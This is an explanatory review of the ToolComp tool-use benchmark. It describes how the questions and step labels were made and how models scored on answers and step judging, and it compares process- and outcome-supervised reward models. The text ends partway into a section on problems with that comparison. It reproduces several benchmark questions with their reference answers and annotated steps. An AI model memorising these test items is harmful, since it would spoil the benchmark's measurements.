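# ToolComp: Scale AI's benchmark for multi-step tool use and process supervision

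## What ToolComp is and how it was built

ToolComp is a benchmark of 485 questions that tests how well language models use software tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) introduced it on 2 January 2025. All four authors worked at Scale AI, a company that labels data and runs evaluations for AI developers. Each question requires several tool calls in a row, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones, and has a final answer that people have checked. Human annotators also followed a model's attempt at each question, marked its steps correct or incorrect, and rewrote the incorrect ones. According to the paper, none of the well-known tool-use benchmarks already had such step labels.

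One of the questions is how many two-inch cubic boxes fit into the biggest U-Haul truck as of 2024. A model has to search for the truck's dimensions and then use them in a short Python program, which returns 356,132. The model needs the search result before it can write the program. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*, the company's leaderboard page for part of the benchmark, defines tool calls as dependent when the output of one has to motivate the input of a later one.

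### Tool calls, steps and reward models

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it use tools, a developer lists them in the prompt, along with the inputs each one takes. The model writes a request in a fixed format. Software outside the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before continuing.

ToolComp uses a format from *ReAct* (2022). *ReAct* expands the set of actions an agent can take, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that writing down reasoning is also an available action. In ToolComp, the model first writes an action plan, a short list of the steps it intends to take. Each ReAct step then has a thought (why the model is about to do something), an action (the tool it picks), an action input (what it sends to the tool) and an observation (what the tool returns). A special action called "finish" ends the run, and its input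 is the final answer. The whole sequence from question to final answer is called a trajectory.

Developers train a reward model to score another model's output, in this case with a probability that the output is correct. They can use the scores to pick the best of many attempts at a question or to guide further training. The reward model learns from labelled examples. Outcome supervision gives each trajectory one label, usually based on whether the final answer was right, and produces an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). Process supervision labels individual steps and produces a process-supervised reward model (PRM). If a model takes eight sensible steps and then botches a calculation, the outcome label marks the whole trajectory as wrong, while step labels show that the error was in the calculation.

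This distinction comes from work on mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on grade-school problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but correct reasoning also required either step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then found that process supervision worked clearly better on a harder set of mathematics problems, and released 800,000 step labels. Nath and colleagues wanted to know whether process supervision had the same advantage in tool use, so they needed tool-use data with labels on the steps.

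### What earlier benchmarks lacked

The closest existing benchmark was GAIA. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote its 466 questions for general-purpose AI assistants, each with one short answer that a program can check. They deliberately did not prescribe a method for reaching the answer. Because there are "possibly many paths" to it, they recorded how many steps and tools their annotators used only as a rough gauge of difficulty, and they referred readers elsewhere for fine-grained testing of tool use. This design works well for producing a score, but when a model gets a question wrong, its developer has to read through the run to find out where it failed.

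Nath and colleagues also objected that a large share of GAIA's questions require web browsing, image understanding or reading various file types. A model can fail those questions without being bad at chaining tools, so they limited ToolComp to text.

The ToolComp paper raises several objections to other benchmarks. Many older ones test a single tool call. Others involve several calls but take place inside a particular code base or database, which puts a general-purpose model at a disadvantage if it has never met that environment. Some compare a model's output with another model's, so they have no verified answer. The paper summarizes these points in a comparison with five benchmarks: GAIA, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, API-Bank, and two unrelated datasets both called ToolBench, one by Qin and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues.

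| Benchmark | Several tools per question | Step labels | Verified final answers | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolComp | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| GAIA | Yes | No | Yes | 23 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| ToolBench (Qin and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | 3,451 |
| API-Bank | No | No | No | 53 |
| ToolBench (Xu and colleagues) | No | No | For 6 of 8 tools | 8 |

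ToolComp is the only benchmark with a full row in its comparison table, which is unsurprising because its developers chose the columns. The entry for GAIA is fair, however, and matches the GAIA paper's description. The table also shows that ToolComp gave up breadth of tools. With only 11, it tests very little of a model's ability to find the right tool among thousands.

### Writing the questions

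Every ToolComp question was meant to require a chain of dependent tool calls and have an answer that a program could check. The first examples were written by hand, each with a note explaining how its writers had arrived at it. In one example, the model must find annual meat consumption and heart attack rates per person for every country, run a linear regression, and return the correlation and the slope. According to its note, fixing the units and the method leaves only one possible answer.

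That argument is a bit optimistic. Two sources for national heart attack rates will rarely agree, so the regression result will depend on which one is used. ToolComp's automatic scoring makes some allowance for this problem in general by accepting numbers within a margin for variation between online sources.

Next, a language model generated new questions from random subsets of the examples and random samples of the tools. It was instructed to write questions a couple of sentences long, suited to a given school grade, that required all of the sampled tools, with later steps depending on earlier ones. It had to avoid naming the tools, since choosing them is part of the test, and to give each question one concrete answer.

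The authors then read the output and sorted it into "Good", "Too Simple" and "Nonsensical", with reasons. They used these judgements as examples for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which classified further questions in the same way. They checked its decisions, corrected mistakes and added more examples. They also gave the filtered-out questions to the generator as examples of what to avoid. They report that only minor mistakes remained after three rounds. Human annotators then edited the questions for clarity and made sure that each had a single correct answer and needed at least two tool calls.

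The finished set has two parts. ToolComp-Enterprise, with 287 questions, is meant to resemble a business setting with many specialised tools, and it allows all 11:

- Google Search, Wikipedia search and Wolfram Alpha (a service that answers factual and mathematical queries)
- a calculator and a Python interpreter
- the current date, current weather and historical weather
- a stock symbol search, daily share prices and prices within the day

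ToolComp-Chat has 198 questions and allows only Google Search and Python, the tools that ordinary chatbots tend to have. The search tool returns short snippets from a results page but does not open the linked pages, so a model often has to work from a sentence fragment.

About 85% of the questions need three or more tool calls, and about 20% need seven or more. The paper also groups them by the length of the human-verified trajectory, with 199 questions at one to four steps, 210 at five to eight and 62 at nine to twelve. These add up to 471 of the 485 questions, and the paper does not explain the missing 14. Most answers are numbers, because numbers are easy to check. A fair share are short strings, and a few are longer lists and dictionaries. Topics include geography, finance, history, physics and chemistry, and many questions involve arithmetic.

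### Labelling the steps

To label the data, Nath and colleagues had a model and a human work through each question together, using the same tools. The model was Fireworks' FireFunction-V1, which they considered the best open-source model for tool use at the time. It served as the policy model, which proposes the plan and the steps.

FireFunction-V1 first wrote an action plan. The annotator approved or rewrote the plan, and the final version went into the model's context. The model then wrote its first ReAct step, and the annotator marked the thought, the action and the action input separately as correct or incorrect. If all three were correct, the model went on to the next step. Otherwise, the annotator had to correct the errors, and the model continued from the corrected step as if it had written it. This went on until the model chose "finish" and the annotator agreed, or until the annotator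 decided there was enough information and changed the action to "finish".

A step counted as "correct" if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, and as "incorrect" if it was nonsensical, wrong, or not a reasonable action towards that answer.

Each question therefore has one complete trajectory that reaches the answer, plus the faulty original of anything the annotator corrected. The paper reports 1,731 step labels in total. That is too few to cover every step in the dataset, since the length bands above imply at least 1,807, but it fits the number of corrected items, which exist in both a faulty and a repaired version. The margins of error in the paper's test of models as judges of steps imply that roughly 455 of these are action plans and the rest are ReAct steps. If that is right, annotators rejected FireFunction-V1's opening plan on about 94% of the questions.

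To check the quality of the dataset, the authors first inspected every example by hand and redid any that had an ambiguous question, a bad step label or a wrong answer. They then reviewed the whole set again with three trusted annotators. Finally, they ran four models that were strong at the time (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) and refined the questions on which all four disagreed with the reference answer once more.

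The last pass is a sensible use of limited checking time, since a question that every model gets wrong is either very hard or contains an error. But it would miss a wrong reference answer if even one of the four models gave the same answer. All four models also appear in the benchmark's published scores, so they had a protection against bad reference answers that the other models did not.

### Japan's population in ten years

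The ToolComp paper includes a full example that shows what the labels mean. The question specifies the method, which is to take Japan's 2023 birth rate, death rate and population, assume no migration, and project the population ten years ahead.

FireFunction-V1 planned to calculate the growth rate and then the future population before searching for the data both calculations needed. The plan then repeated itself. The annotator marked it incorrect and replaced it with a plan to search, calculate and finish.

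In the first step, the model rightly chose Google Search, but its query, "Japan 2023 population growth rate using birth-rate, death-rate, and population", returned a news item about deaths outnumbering births. The annotator marked the thought and the action correct and the query incorrect, then searched for the birth rate per 1,000 people instead. This clearer query returned a Wikipedia snippet that gave the birth rate, 6.6 per 1,000, and, by luck, the death rate, 11.7 per 1,000.

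In its second step, the model searched for the death rate. The annotator marked both the thought and the query incorrect because that number was already available. The annotator then searched for the population instead, and the result was 124.62 million.

In the third step the model correctly turned to Python and then used a population of 124,352,000 and a growth rate of plus 0.0012. Its program printed 125,852,308. The growth rate has the wrong sign, because more people were dying than being born. The annotator's version of the calculation was:

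growth rate = (6.6 − 11.7) / 1,000 = −0.0051

population in ten years = 124,620,000 × (1 − 0.0051)¹⁰ ≈ 118,408,275

For the last step the model took this corrected result and submitted it as "118,408,275". The annotator marked that incorrect too, and submitted "118408275".

The same label covers a vague search query, an unnecessary search, a growth rate that wrongly shows Japan growing instead of shrinking, and two commas. Only the growth rate is a mistake about Japan. The unnecessary search would have been the right move if the Wikipedia snippet had been cut off a few words earlier. The model is told to give an answer that an exact match can verify, but its instructions contain no rule about commas in numbers.

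The step labels also don't fit well with how the benchmark grades final answers. In the main scoring, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with the reference and is instructed to accept numbers within 10%. Under those instructions, the model's wrong projection would pass because it is only 6.3% too high, and so would the answer with commas. A model could even skip the calculation, repeat today's population of 124,620,000 and still be within the margin. Step labels are useful here because the label on the Python code catches an error that the answer check could miss, but the same kind of label also flags the commas.

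### How much a label can support

The labels are useful because they pair a faulty step with its correction. Both steps share the same question, plan and history, so researchers can cleanly test whether a model recognises the better one.

The step labels are much less useful for grading another model's run. Scale AI describes the dataset as holding one valid chain per question, but Nath and colleagues deliberately chose tools with overlapping uses so that several valid chains would exist. When all 11 tools are available, a model could plausibly get population figures from Wolfram Alpha or Wikipedia without using Google. Even if every step in that run were correct, the dataset would have no labels for those steps.

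Every faulty step also came from a single model, FireFunction-V1. If the estimate above is right, about a quarter of the labelled items are plans from that model, which was bad at planning. A newer model that never tries to calculate before it has data will make other kinds of errors, and the labels don't measure how well a judge would spot those. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset of step labels for tool use, took its runs from five models.

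ToolComp's annotators had to decide on the spot whether a step was "reasonable". In mathematics, a step usually follows from the previous ones or it doesn't, so Uesato and colleagues could give their annotators a fairly definite test, which was to find the first step that contains false information or that has to be undone before the right solution is reachable. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training models that retrieve documents as they reason, points out that a search step has to be both logically valid and supported by what the search returned. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and treats the correctness of a single action in agent tasks as something to estimate from the outcome of the run.

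Fan and colleagues addressed this by adding a third label, "neutral", for steps that are exploratory or redundant but not harmful. The search for Japan's death rate would likely get this label. They also had two people label each run independently, and the two agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. After pilot studies had shown that people were less consistent on complicated tool-use tasks, these annotators could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three models.

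The January 2025 ToolComp preprint doesn't report any agreement rate. Scale AI clearly put a lot of work into review, and repeated review will remove slips, but it doesn't show how often two careful people would disagree about whether a search query was good enough. That rate would be the most useful number to have for a binary label based on what is "reasonable".

A final limitation is that ToolComp's labels don't show what a model would have done after its own mistakes, because the annotator fixes each mistake before the model continues. Every step is therefore labeled against a corrected history. Uesato and colleagues instead labeled runs as the model produced them, counting everything after the first major mistake as incorrect. If the annotator had not fixed FireFunction-V1's growth rate of +0.0012, the model might have corrected it because it conflicted with the birth and death rates,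 or it might have submitted 125,852,308. The dataset can't show which, because the annotator had already supplied the right number when the model wrote its final step.

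## How language models scored on answers and on judging steps

Nath and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers on ToolComp. Each model had to answer the questions using the tools and, in a separate test, pick the better of two versions of a step from the annotated trajectories. The newest models date from autumn 2024 and all are long out of date, so the scores are now mostly useful as evidence about the benchmark itself.

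### Final answers

In the answer test, each model wrote its own action plan, called the tools and submitted a final answer. Every model except o1-preview made its tool calls through native function calling, the request format that each developer builds into its own model. The interface for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, didn't support function calling at the time, so the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in the ReAct format. Any model that failed to produce a readable final answer could retry up to three times.

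GPT-4 Turbo then graded each answer as incorrect, correct, or correct with bad formatting, allowing a 10% margin on numbers. Both kinds of correct answer counted as right. The table shows these scores beside the results for exact matching and step judging.

| Model | Answers, graded by GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Answers, exact match (%) | Judging steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61.83 | 38.92 | 80.19 |
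| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 58.68 | 43.52 | 72.61 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 58.44 | 40.60 | 71.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.03 | 42.92 | 66.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.61 | 40.11 | 70.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 56.61 | 43.22 | 69.11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.03 | 36.96 | 64.28 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48.56 | 33.58 | 61.10 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 46.30 | 33.63 | 72.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.19 | 33.10 | 71.62 |
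| GPT-4 | 45.89 | 38.45 | 60.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.03 | 34.70 | 63.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 38.43 | 27.36 | 67.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.74 | 26.19 | 70.75 |
| Command R+ | 26.13 | 0.00 | 61.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.81 | 11.75 | 57.63 |

Nine of the 16 models got fewer than half of the questions right. Most of the scores have a 95% margin of error of about ±4.4 points, which is too wide to rank the leaders. The interval for o1-preview, roughly 57.5% to 66.2%, overlaps those of the next five models. Since every model answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could have distinguished them better, but Nath and colleagues didn't publish one.

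All 16 models scored higher on ToolComp-Enterprise, where they had to choose among 11 tools, than on ToolComp-Chat, where they had two. The averages were 50.46% and 41.08%. The two parts of the benchmark contain different questions, so the gap doesn't show that extra tools make a task easier, but it does suggest that choosing among 11 tools was not the main difficulty. A plausible explanation is that several of the Enterprise tools return clean data, such as a table of daily share prices, while a model working on a Chat question has to find its facts in search snippets.

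To find out why models failed, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo sort the wrong answers on the Enterprise part into categories, and one answer could fall into several. Some categories cover tool use: calling an irrelevant tool, sending a badly formed request, misreading the result, or repeating the same call without using the result. Others cover made-up information, flawed action plans, stopping too early, and final answers that leave out part of what the question asked. The researchers reviewed GPT-4 Turbo's decisions and called them "reasonably accurate", but gave no figure. They also warn that the Llama models sometimes stopped early, called no tools or used the wrong request format, and that software forcing valid output could raise these models' scores. A low score can therefore reflect either poor reasoning or trouble formatting requests reliably.

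### Exact matching

Nath and colleagues also graded the answers with a simple program, to check that GPT-4 Turbo, itself an OpenAI model, wasn't favouring OpenAI's models. The program compares strings ignoring case, compares lists item by item, and accepts numbers within an unstated tolerance.

Every score fell when a program graded the answers instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and the average dropped from 46.64% to 32.81%. Command R+ and o1-preview lost the most. Command R+ went from 26.13% to zero, and o1-preview went from 61.83% to 38.92% and from first place to sixth. The researchers inspected the answers that GPT-4 Turbo had accepted and the program had rejected, and attributed all of the discrepancies to formatting. That is almost certainly right for Command R+, because a model that can reach a quarter of the answers wouldn't score exactly zero unless its output was never in the expected form.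 For the other models, it depends partly on the program's tolerance, which isn't stated. If the tolerance was stricter than 10%, some answers were rejected because they were less accurate.

In ToolComp's figures, the bottom four models stay the same under exact matching but the top five change, although the paper states that both groups stay the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) moves up to second place, and o1-preview drops out of the top five. GPT-4 climbs from eleventh to seventh.

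I'd be wary of treating this as a clean bill of health for the grader.

Apart from Command R+, the models that lost the most were o1-preview, GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4 Turbo, all made by OpenAI. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, lost relatively little. Either messy formatting or a lenient grader could produce this pattern. To find out which, people would have to regrade a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

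Which score matters more depends on how the answer will be used. An answer like "about 356,000 boxes" is fine for a person to read but unusable by a program that expects a bare number.

### Judging steps

In the second test, a model has to pick the better of two versions of the same step, FireFunction-V1's faulty original and an annotator's correction. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each pair appears twice, with the order swapped. The model scores 1 if it picks the correction both times and 0 if it picks the original both times. If it switches its choice when the order changes, or declares a tie at least once, it scores 0.5.

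A model that always picks the first option therefore gets 50%, and so, on average, does one that guesses at random. If w, t and l are the shares of wins, ties and losses, then:

score = w + t/2

w − l = 2 × score − 1

The average score was 67.54%, so wins exceeded losses by about 35 percentage points. The gap was about 60 points for o1-preview, the best judge at 80.19%, and only 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nath and colleagues don't report ties and losses separately, so a score of 67.54% could come from a judge that is often undecided but never wrong, or from one that always decides and is wrong about a third of the time.

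Models found judging action plans about as hard as judging ReAct steps, averaging 66.18% on plans and 68.03% on steps. Command R+ and Llama 3.1 8B scored close to 50% on plans, so there is no good evidence that they could tell a bad plan from its correction. Some corrections only change the format, such as removing the commas from Japan's projected population, so even a model that reasons well may be unable to get a perfect score.

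The researchers looked at where the judges failed, counting ties as failures. Failures were common when the two versions differed only in the action input, such as the search query or the code. They also clustered between 60% and 80% of the way through a trajectory. Nath and colleagues suggest that this is where a model has to combine earlier results into its next tool call, which takes more careful reasoning.

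That may be true, but their figures are counts and shares of failures, not failure rates. If FireFunction-V1 made most of its mistakes in action inputs, most of the pairs would differ there, and most of the failures would occur there too, even if those pairs were no harder than the rest. In the Japan example, only the action input was wrong in three of the four corrected steps. The position result has the same problem. Position is the step number divided by the length of the trajectory, so trajectories of four steps or fewer have no steps in the first fifth. Dividing the failures at each position by the number of pairs there would show whether some positions have higher failure rates.

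### Do good judges give better answers?

Across the 16 models, step-judging scores correlated with answer scores (r = 0.63, p = 0.0084). Nath and colleagues interpret this to mean that models that perform better step by step are more likely to reach the right answer. They add that the correlation is only moderate, possibly because step judging measures something that final answers don't.

There are some large exceptions. Mistral Large 2 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at judging steps (72.67% against 66.46%) but much lower on answers (46.30% against 58.03%). Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo scored nearly the same at judging, yet their answer scores are almost 22 points apart. Trouble with calling tools probably explains part of this, at least for Llama, because a model has to write valid tool requests to answer a question but not to compare two existing steps.

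The correlation also rests on only 16 models. If they were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for r would run from about 0.20 to 0.86, or from weak to strong. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on both tests, lowers r to about 0.50, and leaving out o1-preview as well lowers it to about 0.38. The real uncertainty is larger than the p-value implies because the models aren't independent. Six come from OpenAI, and the list includes two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

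Models that were stronger overall tended to do better on both tests, but the exceptions are large enough that the judging score is a poor substitute for the answer test. The data also don't show that making a model a better judge of steps would improve its answers.

### The last leaderboard scores

Scale AI later tested newer models and published separate leaderboards for the benchmark's two parts. OpenAI's o1 led the Enterprise leaderboard with 70.14%, and o3-mini (high), a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, led the *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* leaderboard with 63.45%.

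These leads are not very meaningful. Scale AI gives a model rank 1 unless another model's interval lies entirely above its own, so 20 of the 35 Enterprise entries share first place, down to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.38%. GPT-4o from May 2024 scored 64.58%, slightly more than GPT-4.5 from February 2025, at 63.76%. The margin printed for o3-mini (high) on Chat, ±5.52 points, looks like an error, because it is identical to the model's margin on Enterprise and 198 questions should give about ±6.7.

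Scale AI last updated the Enterprise page on 23 July 2025, and the newest models named on either board date from February 2025. The company now lists both boards under "Legacy". Its current index, Scale Labs, ranks 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on many benchmarks, but not on ToolComp. No ToolComp scores seem to exist for models of that generation.

### Fixed answers and a changing web

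Running a current model on ToolComp would not fill this gap well. The reference answers date from 2024, but the search, weather and share-price tools return live data. The model's instructions include the current date and require information accurate up to that date, while GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers under instructions to assume that the reference answer is correct. If the true answer has changed since 2024, a model that finds the new one gets no credit unless the two are within 10% of each other.

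A worked example in the grading instructions asks for San Francisco's current temperature and has a fixed reference answer of 78 degrees. GPT-4 Turbo, the grader, is supposed to accept 74 or 80, but a model that correctly reported 60 on a cold day would fail. The example is only an illustration for the grader, and many of the real questions avoid this problem by naming a year, as the U-Haul and Japan questions do. Nath and colleagues don't report how many questions have answers that can change.

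Naming a year doesn't remove the problem entirely, because statistical agencies revise old figures and websites rewrite their pages. ToolComp's search tool returns only snippets, so a number that appeared in the results in 2024 might not appear now, even if it is still correct and online.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked time-sensitive questions from several older datasets and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers, depending on the dataset, were out of date by July 2025. The outdated answers tended to lower newer models' scores more, because those models more often gave the up-to-date answer. ToolComp's share of outdated answers should be lower, because it is newer than those datasets and isn't made up of time-sensitive questions.

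*EverydayBench* (2026) measured a faster kind of drift. Its judge checks an AI agent's claims against the live web pages the agent cites. When the researchers judged the same outputs again, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. The tasks involve facts such as prices and availability, which change much faster than the population of Japan. Comparisons between agents stayed largely stable, but only when the agents were judged at about the same time.

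ToolComp's leaderboards don't meet that condition. The original 16 models have the same scores there as in the January 2025 paper, to two decimal places, so Scale AI evidently reused them instead of rerunning the models. The models it added in 2025 used a later version of the web. If the reference answers weren't updated, any drift in web content would have counted mostly against the newer models, which could partly explain why GPT-4.5 did no better than GPT-4o.

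Scale AI designed its next tool-use benchmark, MCP-Atlas, to avoid the problem. *Actions, Not Words* presented the benchmark in September 2025. Scale AI requires every task to have an answer that stays the same over time, and the documents and databases that the tasks use contain fixed data. In a typical task, a model must find Microsoft's 1986 IPO price, which doesn't change.

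## The experiment comparing process and outcome reward models

Nath and colleagues compared reward models trained on whole trajectories (ORMs) with ones trained on single steps (PRMs) by having each pick the best of many attempts at a question. Their best PRM picked a correct attempt much more often than the ORM did, but only with one of the four rules they tried for combining a PRM's step scores into one score per attempt. With the other three, the PRM did far worse than the ORM.

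### Making the training data

The researchers needed ToolComp's 485 questions for testing, so they generated 75,000 new ones for training, using much the same method. Because human editing at that scale was too expensive, they had GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B answer every question and kept only those on which all four gave the same answer. They found that agreement was a good sign that a question was clear and sensible.

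This filter also favours easy questions. Llama 3.1 70B got only 35.74% of ToolComp's questions right, so the same filter would keep little more than a third of the benchmark, unless all four models often gave the same wrong answer. The reward models were probably trained on easier problems than those in the test.

Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then served as the policy model, the role FireFunction-V1 had in building the benchmark. GPT-4o served as the critic model, in place of the human annotators. For each question, Llama first wrote an action plan and a complete trajectory of up to 15 steps without help. GPT-4o then corrected the plan and the steps as the annotators had, and Llama continued from each corrected version.

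The researchers discarded runs that never reached a final answer. They instructed GPT-4o to be lenient and to assume that the plan and all earlier steps were optimal. GPT-4o made 14,932 corrections, about 1.3 per corrected trajectory. The human annotators seem to have made about 3.6 per question, but they worked with a different policy model and probably on harder questions.

A single critic can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to verify its step labels to reduce such errors.

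Nath and colleagues made three training sets from these runs:

- **ORM:** 11,654 pairs, each with Llama's original trajectory, labelled incorrect, and the version with GPT-4o's corrections, labelled correct.
- **PRM:** 14,932 pairs, each with a faulty step and GPT-4o's correction, both following the same corrected history.
- **Fine-tuned generator:** the 11,654 corrected trajectories, which the researchers used to train a second copy of Llama to answer questions.

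Another part of the paper's appendix puts the number of usable trajectories at 10,342 and doesn't explain the difference.

### Training the reward models

Both kinds of reward model started as Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct. The researchers added a linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at any point in the text into a single number, r. They also inserted a special scoring token wherever they wanted a score. The value of r at that token gives the probability p that the text is correct:

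p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

Training minimised the binary cross-entropy between this probability and the label y, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the text is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect. Although the data come in pairs, the loss is calculated separately for each member.

The ORM has one scoring token, at the end of the trajectory. A PRM has at least one in every step, and its loss is the average over its scoring tokens. The researchers trained each model for three epochs (passes through the data) at five learning rates and kept the version that did best on held-out synthetic data. They repeated this with 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training set.

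### Picking one attempt out of 30

To test the reward models, the researchers generated 50 attempts at every ToolComp question with the original Llama model and another 50 with the fine-tuned generator. They dropped attempts without a final answer. They then drew 30 of the 50 at random, checked whether the reward model's top choice had the right answer, and averaged the results over 500 such draws to get the rank@1 accuracy.

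| Generator | Best PRM (%) | ORM (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct | 42.65 | 23.89 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 60.25 | about 49 | 11 |

The ORM's 49% is inferred from the reported gap. The paper's abstract lists the gaps as "19% and 11%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, using the PRM yielded about 79% more correct answers than using the ORM with the base generator, and a little over 20% more with the fine-tuned one.

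According to Nath and colleagues, the PRM's 60.25% nearly matches the fine-tuned generator's pass@30, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt among the 30. No ranking can exceed that share. So the PRM nearly always picked a correct attempt when there was one.

This result isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 61.83%, because o1-preview submitted one answer per question, while this result came from choosing among 30. The paper also doesn't specify whether GPT-4 Turbo or the exact-match program graded these attempts. If the program graded them, some of the PRM's lead could come from choosing answers in the right format, because GPT-4o's corrections also covered formatting. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since no commercial model scored above 43.52% under exact matching.

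The PRM outperformed the ORM at every training set size and with both generators. Additional training data helped the PRM more with the base generator. The researchers attribute this to the PRM's ability to find a good trajectory among many poor ones.

Its lead was also largest on the questions that took the most steps, nine to twelve in the human-verified trajectory. This fits the main argument for process supervision, but there are only 62 such questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

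### Whole steps or parts of steps

The researchers tested four versions of the PRM. They varied whether it scored a whole ReAct step or each part separately, and whether it also gave a score after the tool's output (the observation). All the figures are for the fine-tuned generator and the full training set.

| PRM version | Scoring tokens in each step | Rank@1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step, with observation | One, after the observation | 60.25 |
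| Whole step, without observation | One, after the action input | 55.43 |
| Parts of step, with observation | Four, one for each part | 49.48 |
| Parts of step, without observation | Three, for the thought, action and action input | 45.70 |

Including the observation added 4 to 5 points, probably because a PRM that scores a step without its result can't account for a search query that looks reasonable but returns nothing useful.

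Scoring whole steps instead of their parts made a bigger difference, of about 10 points. With scores on parts of steps, the PRM did no better than the ORM. The researchers suggest that labels on the parts are noisy and too restrictive, while a label on the whole step lets the model learn what makes one step better than another. If this is right, finer supervision isn't always better, even though the case for PRMs rests on step labels being more informative than trajectory labels.

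The ranking rule may be another reason. The researchers seem to have ranked attempts by their single highest score in all four versions. An eight-step trajectory has eight scores if the PRM scores whole steps, but 24 or 32 if it scores the parts. Many parts are easy to get right, such as the thought that a search is needed. A high score on one of these parts could decide the ranking even though it provides no information about the answer.

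### Four ways to combine the scores

An ORM gives each trajectory one score, but a PRM gives it a list, and the researchers need one number to rank by. They tried four aggregation functions on the step scores from their best PRM, again with the fine-tuned generator:

| Rule | Rank@1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.25 |
| Average | 25.74 |
| Minimum | 23.68 |
| Product | 23.06 |

These differences are very large, considering that every row uses the same PRM, attempts and step scores. On at least 34% of the questions, using the maximum selected a right answer where using the average selected a wrong one. Only the maximum beat the ORM, which scored about 49%. If the researchers had chosen the average in advance, they would have reported that outcome supervision won by about 23 points.

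An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose trajectory A makes a mistake in its second step but recovers and reaches the right answer, with step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Trajectory B makes no obvious mistake but reaches a wrong answer, with step scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Rule | A (right answer) | B (wrong answer) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |
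| Average | 0.74 | 0.78 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.36 | B |

After looking through many trajectories and their scores, Nath and colleagues offered an explanation. They say the minimum and the average penalise any wrong step heavily, even if the model later recovers. The product favours short trajectories because every extra step multiplies the score by a number below one. For instance, ten steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.35, while four steps at 0.8 have a product of 0.41. The maximum avoids both problems and tends to come from a later step, which the researchers consider a better sign of whether a trajectory succeeded.

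Errors are easier to recover from in tool use than in mathematical proof. It's reasonable to judge a proof by its weakest step, because a false line usually ruins everything that depends on it, but a bad search query may only waste one tool call.

But the maximum depends only on a trajectory's highest-scoring step. In the example, A would still have won if its second step had scored 0.01. A trajectory with one excellent search and a botched calculation could beat one in which every step is merely good. The maximum also favors longer trajectories, because they have more chances to produce a high score, whereas the product favors shorter ones.

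### Steps or outcomes?

If the winning score usually comes from a late step, the PRM may work much like an ORM. Every ranked attempt ends with a "finish" step that contains the final answer. The best PRM has a scoring token at the end of that step, which is also where the ORM has its only scoring token. For the last step, both models score the same text from the same position and differ only in their training. Slightly earlier steps can also reveal the outcome, because the output of the last calculation is often the answer.

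The PRM's training makes its success harder to explain. Suppose a model miscalculates Japan's future population as 125,852,308, as FireFunction-V1 did, and then submits that number in the right format. When GPT-4o labelled the training data, it had to assume that the earlier steps were optimal, and under that assumption the submission is a good step. A PRM that had learned only to judge steps this way would give the submission a high score, and taking the maximum step score would reward the wrong answer. Yet the PRM came close to the best possible result, so its highest scores must carry a lot of information about whether the answer is right. The paper doesn't explain how the PRM learned this.

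Ranking attempts by the score of the last step alone would help to answer this. If that worked as well as ranking by the maximum step score, the benefit would come from training on pairs of steps, and scoring the earlier steps at test time would add nothing. Ranking the attempts again with the last step hidden would show how well the PRM can rank them from the earlier steps alone.

The experiment doesn't show that the PRM can identify the steps people judge to be good, because GPT-4o supplied the training labels and the test only checks final answers. The researchers could also have tested the PRM on ToolComp's human step labels, which the comparison doesn't use.

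### Problems with the comparison

The following objections are inferences from the paper's description of its method. Each is a reason the gap could be misleading, but only new experiments could show how much it matters.

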